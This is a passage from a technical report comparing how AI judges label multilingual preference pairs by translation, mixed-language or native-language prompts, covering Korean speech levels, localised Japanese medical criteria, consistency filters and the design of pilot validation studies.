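A label can be wrong even when the translation is accurate and the judge reads the language well, because people in different places understand the same words differently. These invented examples show five kinds of meaning that can decide which response in a preference pair is better.

| Kind of meaning | Example | What a judge may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness level | The Korean endings in 열어 and 열어요, both "opens" | Which ending suits the user |
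| Form of address | Spanish "tú" and "usted", both "you" | Whether the response is familiar or formal |
| Irony | "Menudo amigo tienes", which may come out as "What a friend you have" | The speaker means a bad friend |
| Taboo | Chinese advice to give a grandmother a clock | "Give a clock" sounds like a phrase about attending someone's death |
| Local law and services | "Call 119" in a Japanese medical answer | 119 is the ambulance number in Japan |

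In the first four rows, the English translation loses or blurs something in the original wording, so a judge that reads the original might notice it. In the last row, "Call 119" translates accurately, but a judge that expects another number will mark it down in either language.

### A Korean pair at two speech levels

Respect is the standard example of a principle whose meaning varies with the language. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that in Korean and Japanese, respect depends on honorific registers, and the right register depends on who is speaking to whom.

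Suppose an adult about whom the assistant knows nothing asks, in polite Korean, what time the pharmacy opens. The assistant writes two responses:

| | Korean | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Casual response | 약국은 아홉 시에 문을 열어. | The pharmacy opens at nine. |
| Polite response | 약국은 아홉 시에 문을 열어요. | The pharmacy opens at nine. |

The polite response differs from the casual one only in its last syllable, 요. Koreans use the casual form with close friends and children, and an adult stranger would usually find it rude. A judge applying the principle "Choose the response that is most respectful" should therefore choose the polite response.

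In pivot judging, the judge sees the same English sentence twice. If it reads the pair in both orders, its average will be close to 0.50 and the developer can discard the pair. The outcome can be worse if the translator varies its wording, because the judge may then pick "The pharmacy opens at nine" over "It opens at nine o'clock", or the reverse, for a reason that has no basis in the Korean.

A translator's note could restore the difference: "Response A uses the casual speech level and response B the polite one. The user wrote in polite speech." The note should describe the Korean without evaluating it. If the translator wrote that response A is rude, the judge would only be copying the translator's label. The translator also needs the whole conversation, because the casual response may be better if the user has asked the assistant to speak casually.

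HaloGuard has its translating model name the tone of a prompt before translating it, and a translator's note would pass such a description on to the judge. But a model that can write the note correctly may also be able to judge the Korean pair directly. Notes are therefore most useful when the translator knows Korean better than the judge does, and they help only with differences that the translator notices.

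Reading the Korean doesn't solve the whole problem either. Suppose a third response ends in 엽니다, which is more formal still. A judge that takes "most respectful" literally will prefer it every time, and an assistant trained on those labels may talk to a teenager about video games in the style of a news bulletin. The English principle rarely has this effect on English responses, because English verb endings don't mark levels of formality. The Korean version needs to specify what respect requires in Korean, which a word-for-word translation doesn't do.

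### Translated and localised criteria in Japan

HealthBench, the medical test mentioned earlier, provides the clearest measurement of this problem. Each case has a list of criteria worth positive points for good content or negative points for mistakes. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the case score is the sum of those points divided by the maximum available.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) presents two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench consultations. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria directly into Japanese for the first version. For the second, localised version, it searched the web and drafted changes that cited Japanese sources. A specialist physician then accepted, revised or rejected each draft, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The changes replaced foreign emergency numbers, helplines, drugs, insurance rules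 and blood pressure guidelines with Japanese ones.

In both versions, the criteria, the responses and the judge's instructions are in Japanese, so both count as native judging. They differ mainly in what the criteria require.

In 44 cases the conversation itself was identical in the two versions. This allowed Hisada and colleagues to take the same responses, three from each of 18 models, and have the same judge grade them under both sets of criteria. These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

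| Criteria | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Identical in both versions | 7.3% |
| Translated again, with the same content | 10.7% |
| All criteria with changed text | 17.7% |
| Adapted to Japanese practice | 25.5% |

The first row shows the noise from grading the same thing twice. Rewording the criteria without changing their content adds only about 3 points to that figure, while adapting them to Japanese practice adds about 18. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the criteria require rather than from their wording.

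In one case, a user describes acute chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advises calling 119 for an ambulance, not driving, and using #7119, a Japanese advice line. The source conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, so the translated criteria, though in fluent Japanese, require the Brazilian emergency numbers 191, 192 or 193. They also penalise the response for not telling the patient to take aspirin. The response scores 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the localised ones, although the verdict changed on only four of the 25 criteria.

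The criterion about the emergency call is worth 9 points. None of the 54 responses to this case met the translated version, while 48 met the localised one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the phone number.

This affects preference labels, which compare responses. The 54 responses form 1,431 possible pairs, and in 48 × 6 = 288 of them, one response gives the number and the other doesn't. The translated criterion treats the two as equally bad, so it erases the difference in a fifth of all pairs. It would also award 9 points to a response that told a patient in Japan to call a Brazilian ambulance. Hisada and colleagues didn't train a model on these scores, but training an assistant on them would reward that advice.

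Almost none of this shows in the average scores. Across all 79 cases, localisation raised the models' mean score by only 0.027. The two rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.817, so 14 of the 153 pairs changed order. A developer who checked only the ranking would probably conclude that translation was good enough.

Some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to Japan. More than a third of the problems that the physicians corrected during quality control were faults in the original criteria. In one case, a response could earn 7 points for suggesting that a patient skip or split a dose of an antidepressant and lose 10 for the same suggestion. Such faults remain in the translated version but were corrected in the localised one. Medical judgements can also differ, since two physicians grading the same responses agreed on only 75.6 per cent of verdicts (kappa = 0.51). Still, the Brazilian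 numbers are plainly wrong for Japan, and good Japanese wording did not correct them.

Replacing names is sometimes not enough either. If a criterion about a cough syrup's ingredients were changed only to use a Japanese brand name, it would penalise a true statement about the Japanese product, which has different ingredients. After the specialists had finished, the reviewers found five criteria that looked Japanese but still contained foreign assumptions. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

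The principles in a constitution are more general than these criteria and contain no telephone numbers. "Choose the response most likely to get the user emergency help" would suit both Brazil and Japan. But the judge has to supply the right number itself, and if it expects 911, no one will find the mistake by reading the constitution. In a specific criterion, the foreign assumption is at least written down, so a local expert can correct it.

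The correction takes little reviewer time. The physicians were scheduled to spend about 80 hours on 1,022 criteria, or just under five minutes each. At that pace, local reviewers could check a constitution of 75 principles in about six hours per country, though a principle about respect may take longer to settle than a drug name.

### Local manners and local facts

When a judge applies general principles, the label therefore depends on how much the judge knows about the user's country. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MENLO* with 47 language varieties, counting European and South American Spanish separately, for example. Native speakers translated English prompt templates and filled in local details. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering. Another is about how a guest might help prepare for a local holiday and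 what each task symbolises.

Language models wrote two responses to each prompt, giving 6,423 pairs. At least three annotators from the region graded both responses from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, localised tone or localised factuality. Localised tone covers local expressions and cultural sensitivity. Localised factuality requires the answer to be correct and complete for the place in question.

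Annotators from the same place agreed about localised tone and factuality as closely as they did about fluency. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.83 for localised tone, 0.84 for localised factuality and 0.82 for fluency. This is evidence against treating the localised labels as mere taste. However, Whitehouse and colleagues had screened the annotators and given them detailed rubrics, so untrained speakers would probably agree less.

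AI judges did much worse. GPT-4.1, the best untrained judge, matched the human result (first better, second better or a tie) for 59.2 per cent of pairs when it graded both responses side by side, and for 41.7 per cent when it graded each response separately. This supports pairwise judging for local qualities as well.

All the judges were weakest on local facts. A small Qwen3 judge scored 22.5 for localised factuality, compared with 43.1 for tone, 32.8 for localised tone and 32.2 for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 100 that averages success over the five grades. Training it barely helped. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges a search tool or other outside sources. They don't compare judging in translation with judging in the original language, but neither method can supply facts the judge lacks, such as what people cook for a particular festival.

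Whitehouse and colleagues then trained an assistant on the judge's feedback, which most studies of multilingual judges don't do. They left out localised factuality because the judge was poor at it. The table compares the assistant before and after training in ten widely used languages. The AI judge in the table is a different model from the one that gave the feedback.

| Graded by | Score before | Score after | Trained version better | Untrained version better |
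|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| People | 3.31 | 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The feedback worked, since people preferred the trained version more often than the untrained one. But the gain was 0.86 points when the AI judged and 0.36 when people did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges reward "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". For example, a response might be so full of Mexican slang that a Mexican user would find it tiresome, but an AI judge could mistake the slang for local colour. If so, a second AI judge is a poor check on the first, because both may reward the same caricature.

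### Does the language bring the culture with it?

One hope for native judging is that a model judging in Korean will also judge more as Koreans do. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result that seemed to support this. It compared models' answers to prompts in their original language with their answers to English translations of the same prompts. The models were answering questions, not judging, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether to judge in translation or in the original language.

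On six standard tests, translating into English usually gave higher scores. GPT-3.5's average score in languages with less web text rose from 40.8 with everything in the original language to 59.0 with Google Translate. But most of these tests consisted of questions translated from English, so they had little local content.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on real requests that users had sent to ChatGPT in ten languages. GPT-3.5 did better on the original text than on an English translation when the requests were in Japanese, Chinese or Spanish. They also used school exam questions on language and social science, one of which asks about a Swahili proverb. Two models built for Chinese and English, Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, did worse when the Chinese questions were translated into English.

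The study's results depend on the model, although people often cite it for the rule that translation suits standard tasks and the original language suits cultural ones. Llama-2-70B, trained mostly on English, did better with translation in every language, even on the exam questions and the real requests. It handled the original text so poorly that the meaning lost in translation hardly mattered. The same break-even point applies here, except that the translator's errors do more harm on cultural questions.

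The models in that study are old, and newer ones have far less trouble with other languages. But the questions GPT-6.1 answered so consistently have the same right answer everywhere, so that result doesn't show whether the model knows local practice.

Hisada and colleagues' results are more useful here because all 18 models answered the same patients in Japanese. On the criteria specific to Japan, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.68 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.21. Evidently, a Japanese prompt doesn't make a model answer like a Japanese doctor if the model never learned Japanese medical practice. Further training on Japanese text raised the small Qwen model's score by 0.17, much more than would be expected from any change of prompt language.

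Values may be harder to carry across languages than facts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' decisions in moral dilemmas with the decisions and moral values of people who answered in the same language. The models' decisions changed with the language, but they matched its speakers' values only occasionally and with no consistent pattern.

If that also holds for judges, a flip between English and Hindi is not evidence that the Hindi verdict is the more Indian one. The judge may simply be worse at Hindi, or have picked up a slant from its Hindi training data. The models in Samway and colleagues' study endorsed limits on human rights more in Hindi than in English, but the study doesn't show that Hindi speakers do. A judge given a written principle has less freedom than a model deciding a dilemma on its own, so the effect on labels may be smaller.

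### What a consistency filter discards

Some developers treat any label that changes with the language as damage and remove the item. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, built such a filter at NVIDIA for a safety classifier, which labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They started from English data and produced versions in eight other languages, in five steps:

1. A language model picks out the English items that are tied to a particular culture.
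2. A second model rewrites these for the target culture, still in English, changing names, foods, festivals and places while keeping the intent.
3. Four models vote on whether the rewritten item is safe, and it stays only if the majority agrees with the original label.
4. Google Translate turns the items into the target language.
5. A back-translation returns each one to English. A safety model labels the original English and the back-translation, and the item stays only if the two labels match.

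The last step catches translations that turn a dangerous request into a harmless one. Like other back-translation checks, it also rejects some good translations, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Its larger weakness is that the safety model processes only English. A sentence that is harmless in English but offensive in Thai can be translated back into the same harmless English, so it stays in the data with the wrong label.

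The vote in the third step removes something more valuable, the items that could teach a classifier where cultures differ. For example, most people would call the invented prompt "Write a joke about the king's new haircut" safe. But Thai is one of the eight languages, and insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. If the four models call the Thai version unsafe, the labels no longer match and the filter drops the item. The filter keeps only the cases on which cultures agree, which makes it look in the finished data as if they always agree.

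A filter of this kind, applied to preference pairs, would remove the two Korean responses about the pharmacy because translation changes their label: the polite one wins in Korean, but the English versions tie. If the filter removed every such pair, the remaining labels would look highly consistent, but the assistant would get no feedback on speech levels.

The filtering helped Joshi and colleagues' classifier. Its average score on eight tests rose from 83.1 to 84.2 out of 100 when they added the back-translation check and a filter for poor translations. Its score also rose, from 90.0 to 91.5, on a test that people had translated and annotated for culturally specific insults. So the discarded items probably included more bad translations than real cultural differences. Because they added both filters at once, the gain can't be credited to either alone.

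A developer could keep most of this benefit and lose less by setting the rejected items aside instead of deleting them. A speaker of the language can then sort a sample into translation errors, which should be deleted, and real differences, which should be kept with the local label.

### Shared principles and local versions

There is a serious case for holding every language to one standard. Some principles are meant to apply everywhere, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was. If the developer wants the assistant to refuse to help a stalker, it should refuse in Korean, Thai and Spanish alike, and a judge that is more lenient in one of them is making a mistake. Under such a principle, any change of verdict between English and Hindi is an error, whatever its cause.

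Native judging doesn't guarantee that responses are judged by local norms, because a judge trained mostly on English may read Korean fluently and still apply American expectations. For example, Koreans often ask a new acquaintance's age, partly because it helps them choose a speech level. A judge that applies American expectations about privacy might mark down a response that suggests asking. In that case, native judging would produce the same label as pivot judging.

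A single standard is hard to make culturally neutral because somebody has to write it. The principle about respect came from members of the American public, so a developer who applies it everywhere has made a cultural choice.

Shan and Shao propose a division of labour, with broad principles shared by all languages and separate versions that spell out what each one means locally. In their notation, the criteria for a response come from a distribution P(R | x, ℓ, d, z), in which the rubric R depends on the prompt x, the language ℓ, the dialect d, and the relationship and social setting z. Factual accuracy would hardly vary with the last three, while formality would vary with all of them. They haven't tested the proposal. Here is how it might look for four principles:

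| Principle | Shared part | Local part |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Don't demean the user | Speech level and form of address |
| Privacy | Tell as few people as possible | Which details people regard as private |
| Emergency help | Get the user to help quickly | Numbers, services and standard first aid |
| Refusing to help with violence | Nearly all of it | Local slang for weapons or threats |

When a verdict changes between the original language and the English translation, the English verdict is a fair reference for meaning that cultures share, if the translation is sound. For meaning specific to one place, the English verdict deserves no extra weight, and only people from that place can say which verdict is right.

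The local version should specify a country as well as a language. A Portuguese principle that tells users to call 192 is correct in Brazil but not in Portugal, where the number is 112. Judges' accuracy can also differ between varieties of one language. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the small Qwen judge, its accuracy on pairs fell by 15.4 points in European Spanish and rose by 2.6 points in Mexican Spanish.

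For Korean, the local part of the respect principle could be "Choose the response whose speech level best fits the user's own messages and requests." This wording favours the polite answer about the pharmacy without favouring the most formal ending in every conversation. It also avoids the negations and exceptions that made judges disagree about Korean rubrics.

The joke about the king is harder to judge because the shared and local parts conflict. One developer may believe that people everywhere should be free to laugh at their rulers, and want the same label in Thai as in English. Another may prefer a response that warns the user about the law before telling the joke. A judge can apply either policy in either language, but only if the developer writes the chosen policy into the principle.

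## Studies that compare the routes directly

As of October 2026, no study seems to have labelled the same preference pairs by pivot, mixed and native judging, under the principles of a constitution, and compared the labels with native speakers' own. A developer choosing a route would learn most from such a study. Samway and colleagues came closest. They had answers about human rights scored both in English translation and in the original language, but they had no reference scores from native speakers.

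The other direct comparisons concern different kinds of label. Their set-ups often explain the results at least as well as the routes do.

### African translations scored three ways

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They tested nine prompt styles on four open judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) in 27 languages and collected 1.07 million scores. Most of the items were human-written reference texts, nearly all of which deserve high marks. Scores on these texts show how a prompt changes a judge's scoring, but not whether it makes the judge more accurate.

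SSA-MTE is the useful part for assessing accuracy. It contains 12,565 machine translations in 11 African languages that people had graded for quality. The table shows the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages are calculated from the four judges' figures.

| Prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Average |
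|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| Mixed | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Native | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.361 |
| Mixed, with an expert role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.402 |

Mixed judging beat pivot judging with every judge, by 0.075 to 0.132. Native judging did slightly better than mixed judging with Gemma and both Qwen models, but much worse with Aya, where it fell below pivot judging.

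The last row also uses mixed judging, but its English prompt introduces the judge as a professional translator who specialises in the language pair. With Aya, this prompt scored 0.078 higher than the ordinary mixed prompt, while the two Qwen models gained only about 0.02 from switching to native prompts. A developer who compares one English prompt with one Swahili prompt could therefore easily attribute a difference to the language when the wording caused it.

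Native prompts also changed the average scores the judges gave. Compared with a plain English prompt, Gemma's average rose by 0.83, while Aya's fell by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' fell by 0.20 and 0.10.

Almost any change of prompt might have produced much of Gemma's rise. Under the plain English prompt, Gemma gave oddly low scores, such as an average of 2.29 out of 5 for reference answers to questions. All the other prompt styles brought its scores back into line with those of the other judges.

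Aya's scores fell most in Yoruba (by 2.16 points), Hausa (1.56) and Swahili (1.20). Bad prompt translations could explain part of those drops, because native speakers had checked the templates only in French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian. They can't be the whole explanation, because Aya's Persian scores also fell, by 1.19. Mehrabi and colleagues suspect, but don't test, that prompts in the target language disrupt the multilingual processing Aya learned in training.

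Across the whole study, the choice of judge explained 8.7 per cent of the variation in scores, the choice of prompt explained 1.2 per cent, and the interaction between the two explained another 5.6 per cent. A prompt's effect therefore depends mostly on the judge, so a developer should compare routes using the judge that will write the labels.

### Why pivot judging did badly

The African data is a hard test for pivot judging because the items are translations, and the rubric has the judge score fluency and terminology as well as meaning. Translation into English tends to repair bad Swahili, so the judge misses faults that the human graders saw. The published prompts also include a reference translation in Swahili, which is harder for the judge to use when it reads the text in English. A label under the privacy principle depends much more on meaning, so pivot judging should lose less accuracy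 there.

The judge also does its own translating inside the prompt, so a judge that reads Yoruba badly will translate it badly too. A developer would normally choose pivot judging to avoid this problem, by pairing a good translator with a judge that is strong in English, but the study tests a style of prompt and not that pipeline.

Some evidence suggests that the prompt, rather than translation, caused pivot judging's worse results. Mehrabi and colleagues report averages over three human-scored datasets, 0.422 for mixed judging and 0.321 for pivot judging. The datasets are the African data, 1,600 English summaries, and 500 translations that the paper describes as English in one place and as English to German in another. If the averages weight the datasets equally, mixed judging must have averaged about 0.45 on the summaries and translations, and pivot judging about 0.35. That gap of 0.10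 is about as large as the 0.09 gap on the African data, even though at least one of the other two datasets contains nothing to translate. Asking the judge to work in two steps may therefore account for the whole difference.

Pooling 11 languages also weakens the correlations as evidence about preference labels. Language explained 32.5 per cent of the variation in translation scores with the African data included and 3.0 per cent without it, so translation quality probably differs a great deal between these languages. A judge can then raise its correlation by scoring all Yoruba translations below all Swahili ones, which doesn't help it choose between two responses in Yoruba.

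Consistency across languages is a poor guide here, because if some languages really do have worse translations, a good judge should score them lower. Pivot prompts gave the most even scores across languages. On translation and summarisation, the standard deviation of the language averages was 10 per cent of the mean for pivot judging, 12 per cent for mixed and 16 per cent for native. However, pivot judging agreed least with people.

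### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, compared all three routes and then trained models on the labels. Their method takes the preferences from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained with direct preference optimisation on English AI feedback. It uses no written principle and produces no verdict to parse.

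That training makes preferred kinds of response more probable than they were before. The change in probability can therefore serve as a score, called the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β is a scaling constant, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.1 in training. Suppose training raised the log probability of one response from −95 to −80 and of another from −75 to −70. The first gets a reward of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the second gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the first ranks higher even though the trained model is still less likely to write it.

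The three routes differ in what stands for x and y:

| Route | Prompt (x) | Response (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | English | English translation |
| Native | Original language | Original language |
| Mixed | English, with a request to answer in the original language | Original language |

In each case, Yang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length, because preference training tends to favour long answers. They sampled ten responses per prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair.

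To check the labels, they took 100 of the pairs that the mixed reward had chosen in each language and had GPT-4o pick the better response. These are the shares of labels that agreed with GPT-4o:

| Reward | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Native | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Mixed | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Separate reward model | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

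On English pairs, where the three routes are the same, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 71 per cent of the time. The last row is a conventional reward model trained on multilingual preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It averaged 62 per cent outside English, close to the mixed reward's 65 per cent and better than the native reward's 56 per cent. A conventional reward model can apparently handle these languages without the mixed reward's English prompt, so the native reward's weakness may come from its being an implicit reward.

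The test favours the mixed reward because it used the pairs of responses which that reward scored furthest apart, where its preference was strongest. If the other rewards were tested on the same pairs, they did not have this advantage.

The reference labels are also a problem because they came from mixed judging by another model: GPT-4o read the responses in their original language under English instructions. Those instructions included checking that an answer was in the right language, grammatical and fluent, all of which translation into English hides. The mixed reward's prompt also includes an explicit request for the right language. Yang and colleagues didn't ask native speakers whether they agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

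### Why the translated labels were no better than chance

These advantages can't fully account for the pivot reward's results, which are no better than guessing. Its average of 47 per cent on 400 pairs is close enough to 50 to be chance, and GPT-4o could declare a tie, which may have lowered every figure. By the earlier formula, a reward that is right 71 per cent of the time in English falls to 50 per cent only if translation erases the difference between the responses in every pair. Even a small model translating from Spanish, German and French surely doesn't do that.

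Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. It probably distorted some of them, because the model translated each response without seeing the prompt, and "su carné" can then become "your identity card". Another problem is that the implicit reward measures how training changed the probability of the exact words in a response, and the model didn't choose the words of a translation when answering an English prompt. An odd phrase in the translation could affect the reward more than the content does. A judge that reads the text and applies a principle should be less sensitive to such phrasing, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the pivot judging described in earlier sections.

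The training results are still worth having, since so few studies go this far. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama model for one round on each set of labels, with 3,000 prompts per language. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model, after an adjustment for length:

| Labels used for training | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
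|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Pivot | 8.7% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Native | 12.6% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Mixed | 14.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 17.1% |

Training on the pivot labels left the model worse in all four languages than no further training.

Much of the drop is due to the adjustment for answer length. Without it, the pivot-trained model won an average of 11.9 per cent of comparisons in these languages, down from 12.8 per cent before training. Its answers grew more than with either of the other routes, from about 1,700 to 2,200 characters on average across all five languages, including English. The model seems to have learned to write longer answers without making them better.

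The model may also have learned to answer in the wrong language. Pivot judging hides this mistake, but GPT-4 might well mark it down in the final test. Running a language detector on the trained models' answers would show whether this happened.

All four languages have plenty of training text, so the comparison leaves out languages that the judge reads badly, where pivot judging could help most. Yang and colleagues tried Bengali, Swahili and Thai, but only with the mixed reward. After two rounds, the unadjusted win rate rose from 14.2 to 29.6 per cent in Thai and from 3.4 to 6.3 per cent in Swahili. Nobody knows whether translated labels would have done better or worse in Swahili.

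### An early comparison with GPT-3.5

Researchers had to choose between translation and the original language before most of these judges existed. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) studied how many languages a model must be trained on before it can chat in others. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 instructions in English to grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

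Kew and colleagues tested whether to translate answers into English before judging them. In one version, GPT-3.5 read the prompt and answer in the original language. In the other, it read its own English translation of the answer, alongside the English prompt that the researchers had translated to create the foreign one. The two versions produced similar score distributions in most languages, though GPT-3.5 gave slightly higher scores when it read the original in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese, Russian and Korean. The average scores hardly differed, so the researchers chose direct judging, which cost less and avoided translation errors.

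They took the higher scores as a sign that the judge was too lenient in those languages, which fits the score inflation found in newer judges. The translation prompt makes this reading a little more plausible, because it included instructions to use correct grammar and natural wording, which should have raised the translations' scores if it improved the answers. But the translations may have lost good content, and without human labels the comparison can't distinguish leniency from translation damage. Like Samway and colleagues' check, it compares only score distributions, not individual scores.

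Kew and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, used as a judge, sometimes missed that an answer was in a different language from the prompt, even though it was given both. They therefore ran a language detector and gave every such answer the lowest score. Leaving responses untranslated lets a judge detect a reply in the wrong language, but doesn't guarantee that the judge will penalise it.

### Instructions in a third language

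*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, by Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), addresses the narrower choice between mixed and native judging. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions and then estimated whether their own answers were right. The question, the answer and the instruction to check it could each be in any of six languages. The researchers kept each answer fixed, changed the language of the checking instruction, and measured the probability the model gave to the word "True". They never translated an answer, so the study does not include pivot judging.

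AUROC, the standard measure of how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones, is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is fairly close to what a preference label requires. On average, changing the language of the instruction changed AUROC by at most 0.02 on each of the three tests.

Matching the instruction's language to the answer's seemed to help more, by 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the tests. But most of that gain disappears when the question is already in the same language as the answer, as it normally is in a preference pair. On a test about the history, culture and famous people of different countries, the published estimates imply that using native-language instructions for such a pair adds only about 0.002. Native-language instructions did no harm there, but so small a gain would hardly justify translating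 a constitution.

The instruction's language had a clearer effect on calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the share of answers that are right. The average mismatch differed by up to 0.04 between languages and was lowest with French instructions on all three tests. Individual cases varied far more, and one correct French answer received a probability of 1.00 with English or French instructions but less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi. A developer who trains on soft labels such as 0.8 and 0.2 should therefore check the probabilities as well as the winners in each language.

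Yeom and colleagues also show how an automatic reference can hide a language effect. They first had a multilingual judge decide which answers to a multiple-choice test were correct. In a sample, the judge accepted 66.0 per cent of the answers, while human reviewers accepted only 37.9 per cent. By the judge's decisions, the models were 3.8 percentage points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones. When the researchers instead checked whether the chosen option was the right one, the gap was 19.8 points. Errors in the Hindi questions may explain part of that gap, but the judge's decisions hid most of it. GPT-4o's labels in the study by Yang and colleagues could contain similar errors, which only a check by native speakers would reveal.

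### The comparisons side by side

Only the first two studies in the table can show which of the three routes gives the most accurate labels. Neither tested pivot judging with both a separate, capable translator and a judge that reads for meaning, so its poor results in those studies are weak grounds for rejecting it.

| Study | Configurations | Reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Pivot (translation inside the judge's prompt), mixed and native | Human scores for African-language translations | Mixed beat pivot with all four judges; native was best of the three with Gemma and worst with Aya |
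| Yang and colleagues | Pivot, mixed and native, using an implicit reward | GPT-4o reading the original language | Agreement outside English was 65% for mixed, 56% for native and 47% for pivot; training on pivot labels made the model worse |
| Kew and colleagues | Pivot and mixed | None | Similar scores; mixed slightly higher for non-Latin scripts |
| Samway and colleagues | Pivot, and the original text with the same rubric | None for the comparison | Similar scores in most languages; pivot more extreme in Zulu |
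| Yeom and colleagues | Mixed and native instructions for checking a model's own answers | Option matching, or a judge that people checked on a sample | Little effect on telling right answers from wrong; more on calibration |

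## Testing the routes, combining them and training on the labels

A developer can't tell from the published comparisons which route suits a particular judge, constitution and language. The developer can find out by running a pilot in which native speakers label a few hundred preference pairs and the judge labels the same pairs by each route.

Researchers often don't check a language model's judgments against human or other trusted labels. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examines 33 papers that used a language model to judge text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Researchers made this comparison in at least one language in 23 of the papers, measured only the judge's consistency in two, and did neither in eight.

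Even some of the 23 papers with a check leave large gaps. In one, the researchers built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Three of the eight papers without any check involved judging text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

The survey's checklist for authors includes questions about whether they validated the judge in every language they used it for, had people evaluate at least a sample in each language, gave confidence estimates for each, and documented the raters' language skills and expertise. These questions also apply to judges that write training labels.

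### Setting up the pilot

Each language needs its own pilot. In a study of ten Indian languages that the survey describes, GPT-4 and human raters agreed moderately well overall when comparing two responses (an average kappa of 0.49), but they agreed very little in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, so a good result in Hindi would have been a poor guide to those three.

Suppose the developer has to choose a route for Korean and collects 400 pairs. Half the prompts are translated from English, to allow comparison with other languages. Korean speakers write the other half, which are closer than the translated ones to what Korean users will ask. The assistant writes all the responses in Korean, as it will in training.

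Before any judging, two Korean speakers mark the pairs whose label could depend on culture, for example on speech level, custom or local law. If they saw the verdicts first, they could unintentionally mark the pairs that favour one route.

Three other Korean speakers then label every pair in Korean under the principle, without seeing the judge's labels. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. They will sometimes make the same mistake, so the real figure will probably be lower. They may also call a tie. The developer should replace pairs without a majority and report how many it replaced. At five minutes per reading, 1,200 readings take 100 hours.

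The judge's part takes few resources by comparison. Labelling 400 pairs by all three routes, with the responses in both orders, takes 2,400 calls. The developer should also repeat the calls for about 50 pairs with nothing changed. If the verdict changes on 5 of the 50, some disagreements between routes will come from ordinary variation rather than language.

This variation can be large. In another study in the survey, GPT-4 ranked the same seven responses five times, in a new random order each time. Only 8.4 per cent of the top-ranked responses kept the same rank in all five trials. Because the order changed every time, the study can't separate the effect of order from random variation, so the pilot should test the two separately.

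### One average, two opposite results

Here are invented results for two of the routes:

| | Native right | Native wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot right | 300 | 42 | 342 |
| Pivot wrong | 26 | 32 | 58 |
| Total | 326 | 74 | 400 |

Pivot judging is right on 342 of the 400 pairs, or 85.5 per cent, and native judging on 326, or 81.5 per cent. McNemar's test shows whether a gap like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 332 pairs on which both routes are right or both are wrong, since those can't favour either. If the routes were equally accurate, the other 68 pairs should split about evenly, 34 to each. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

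(42 − 26)² / (42 + 26) = 256 / 68 = 3.76

A result has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this one falls just short. If the routes were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 5.2 per cent of pilots. The developer shouldn't make much of the narrow miss, because the value would be 4.76 if one of native judging's 26 pairs had gone to pivot judging instead.

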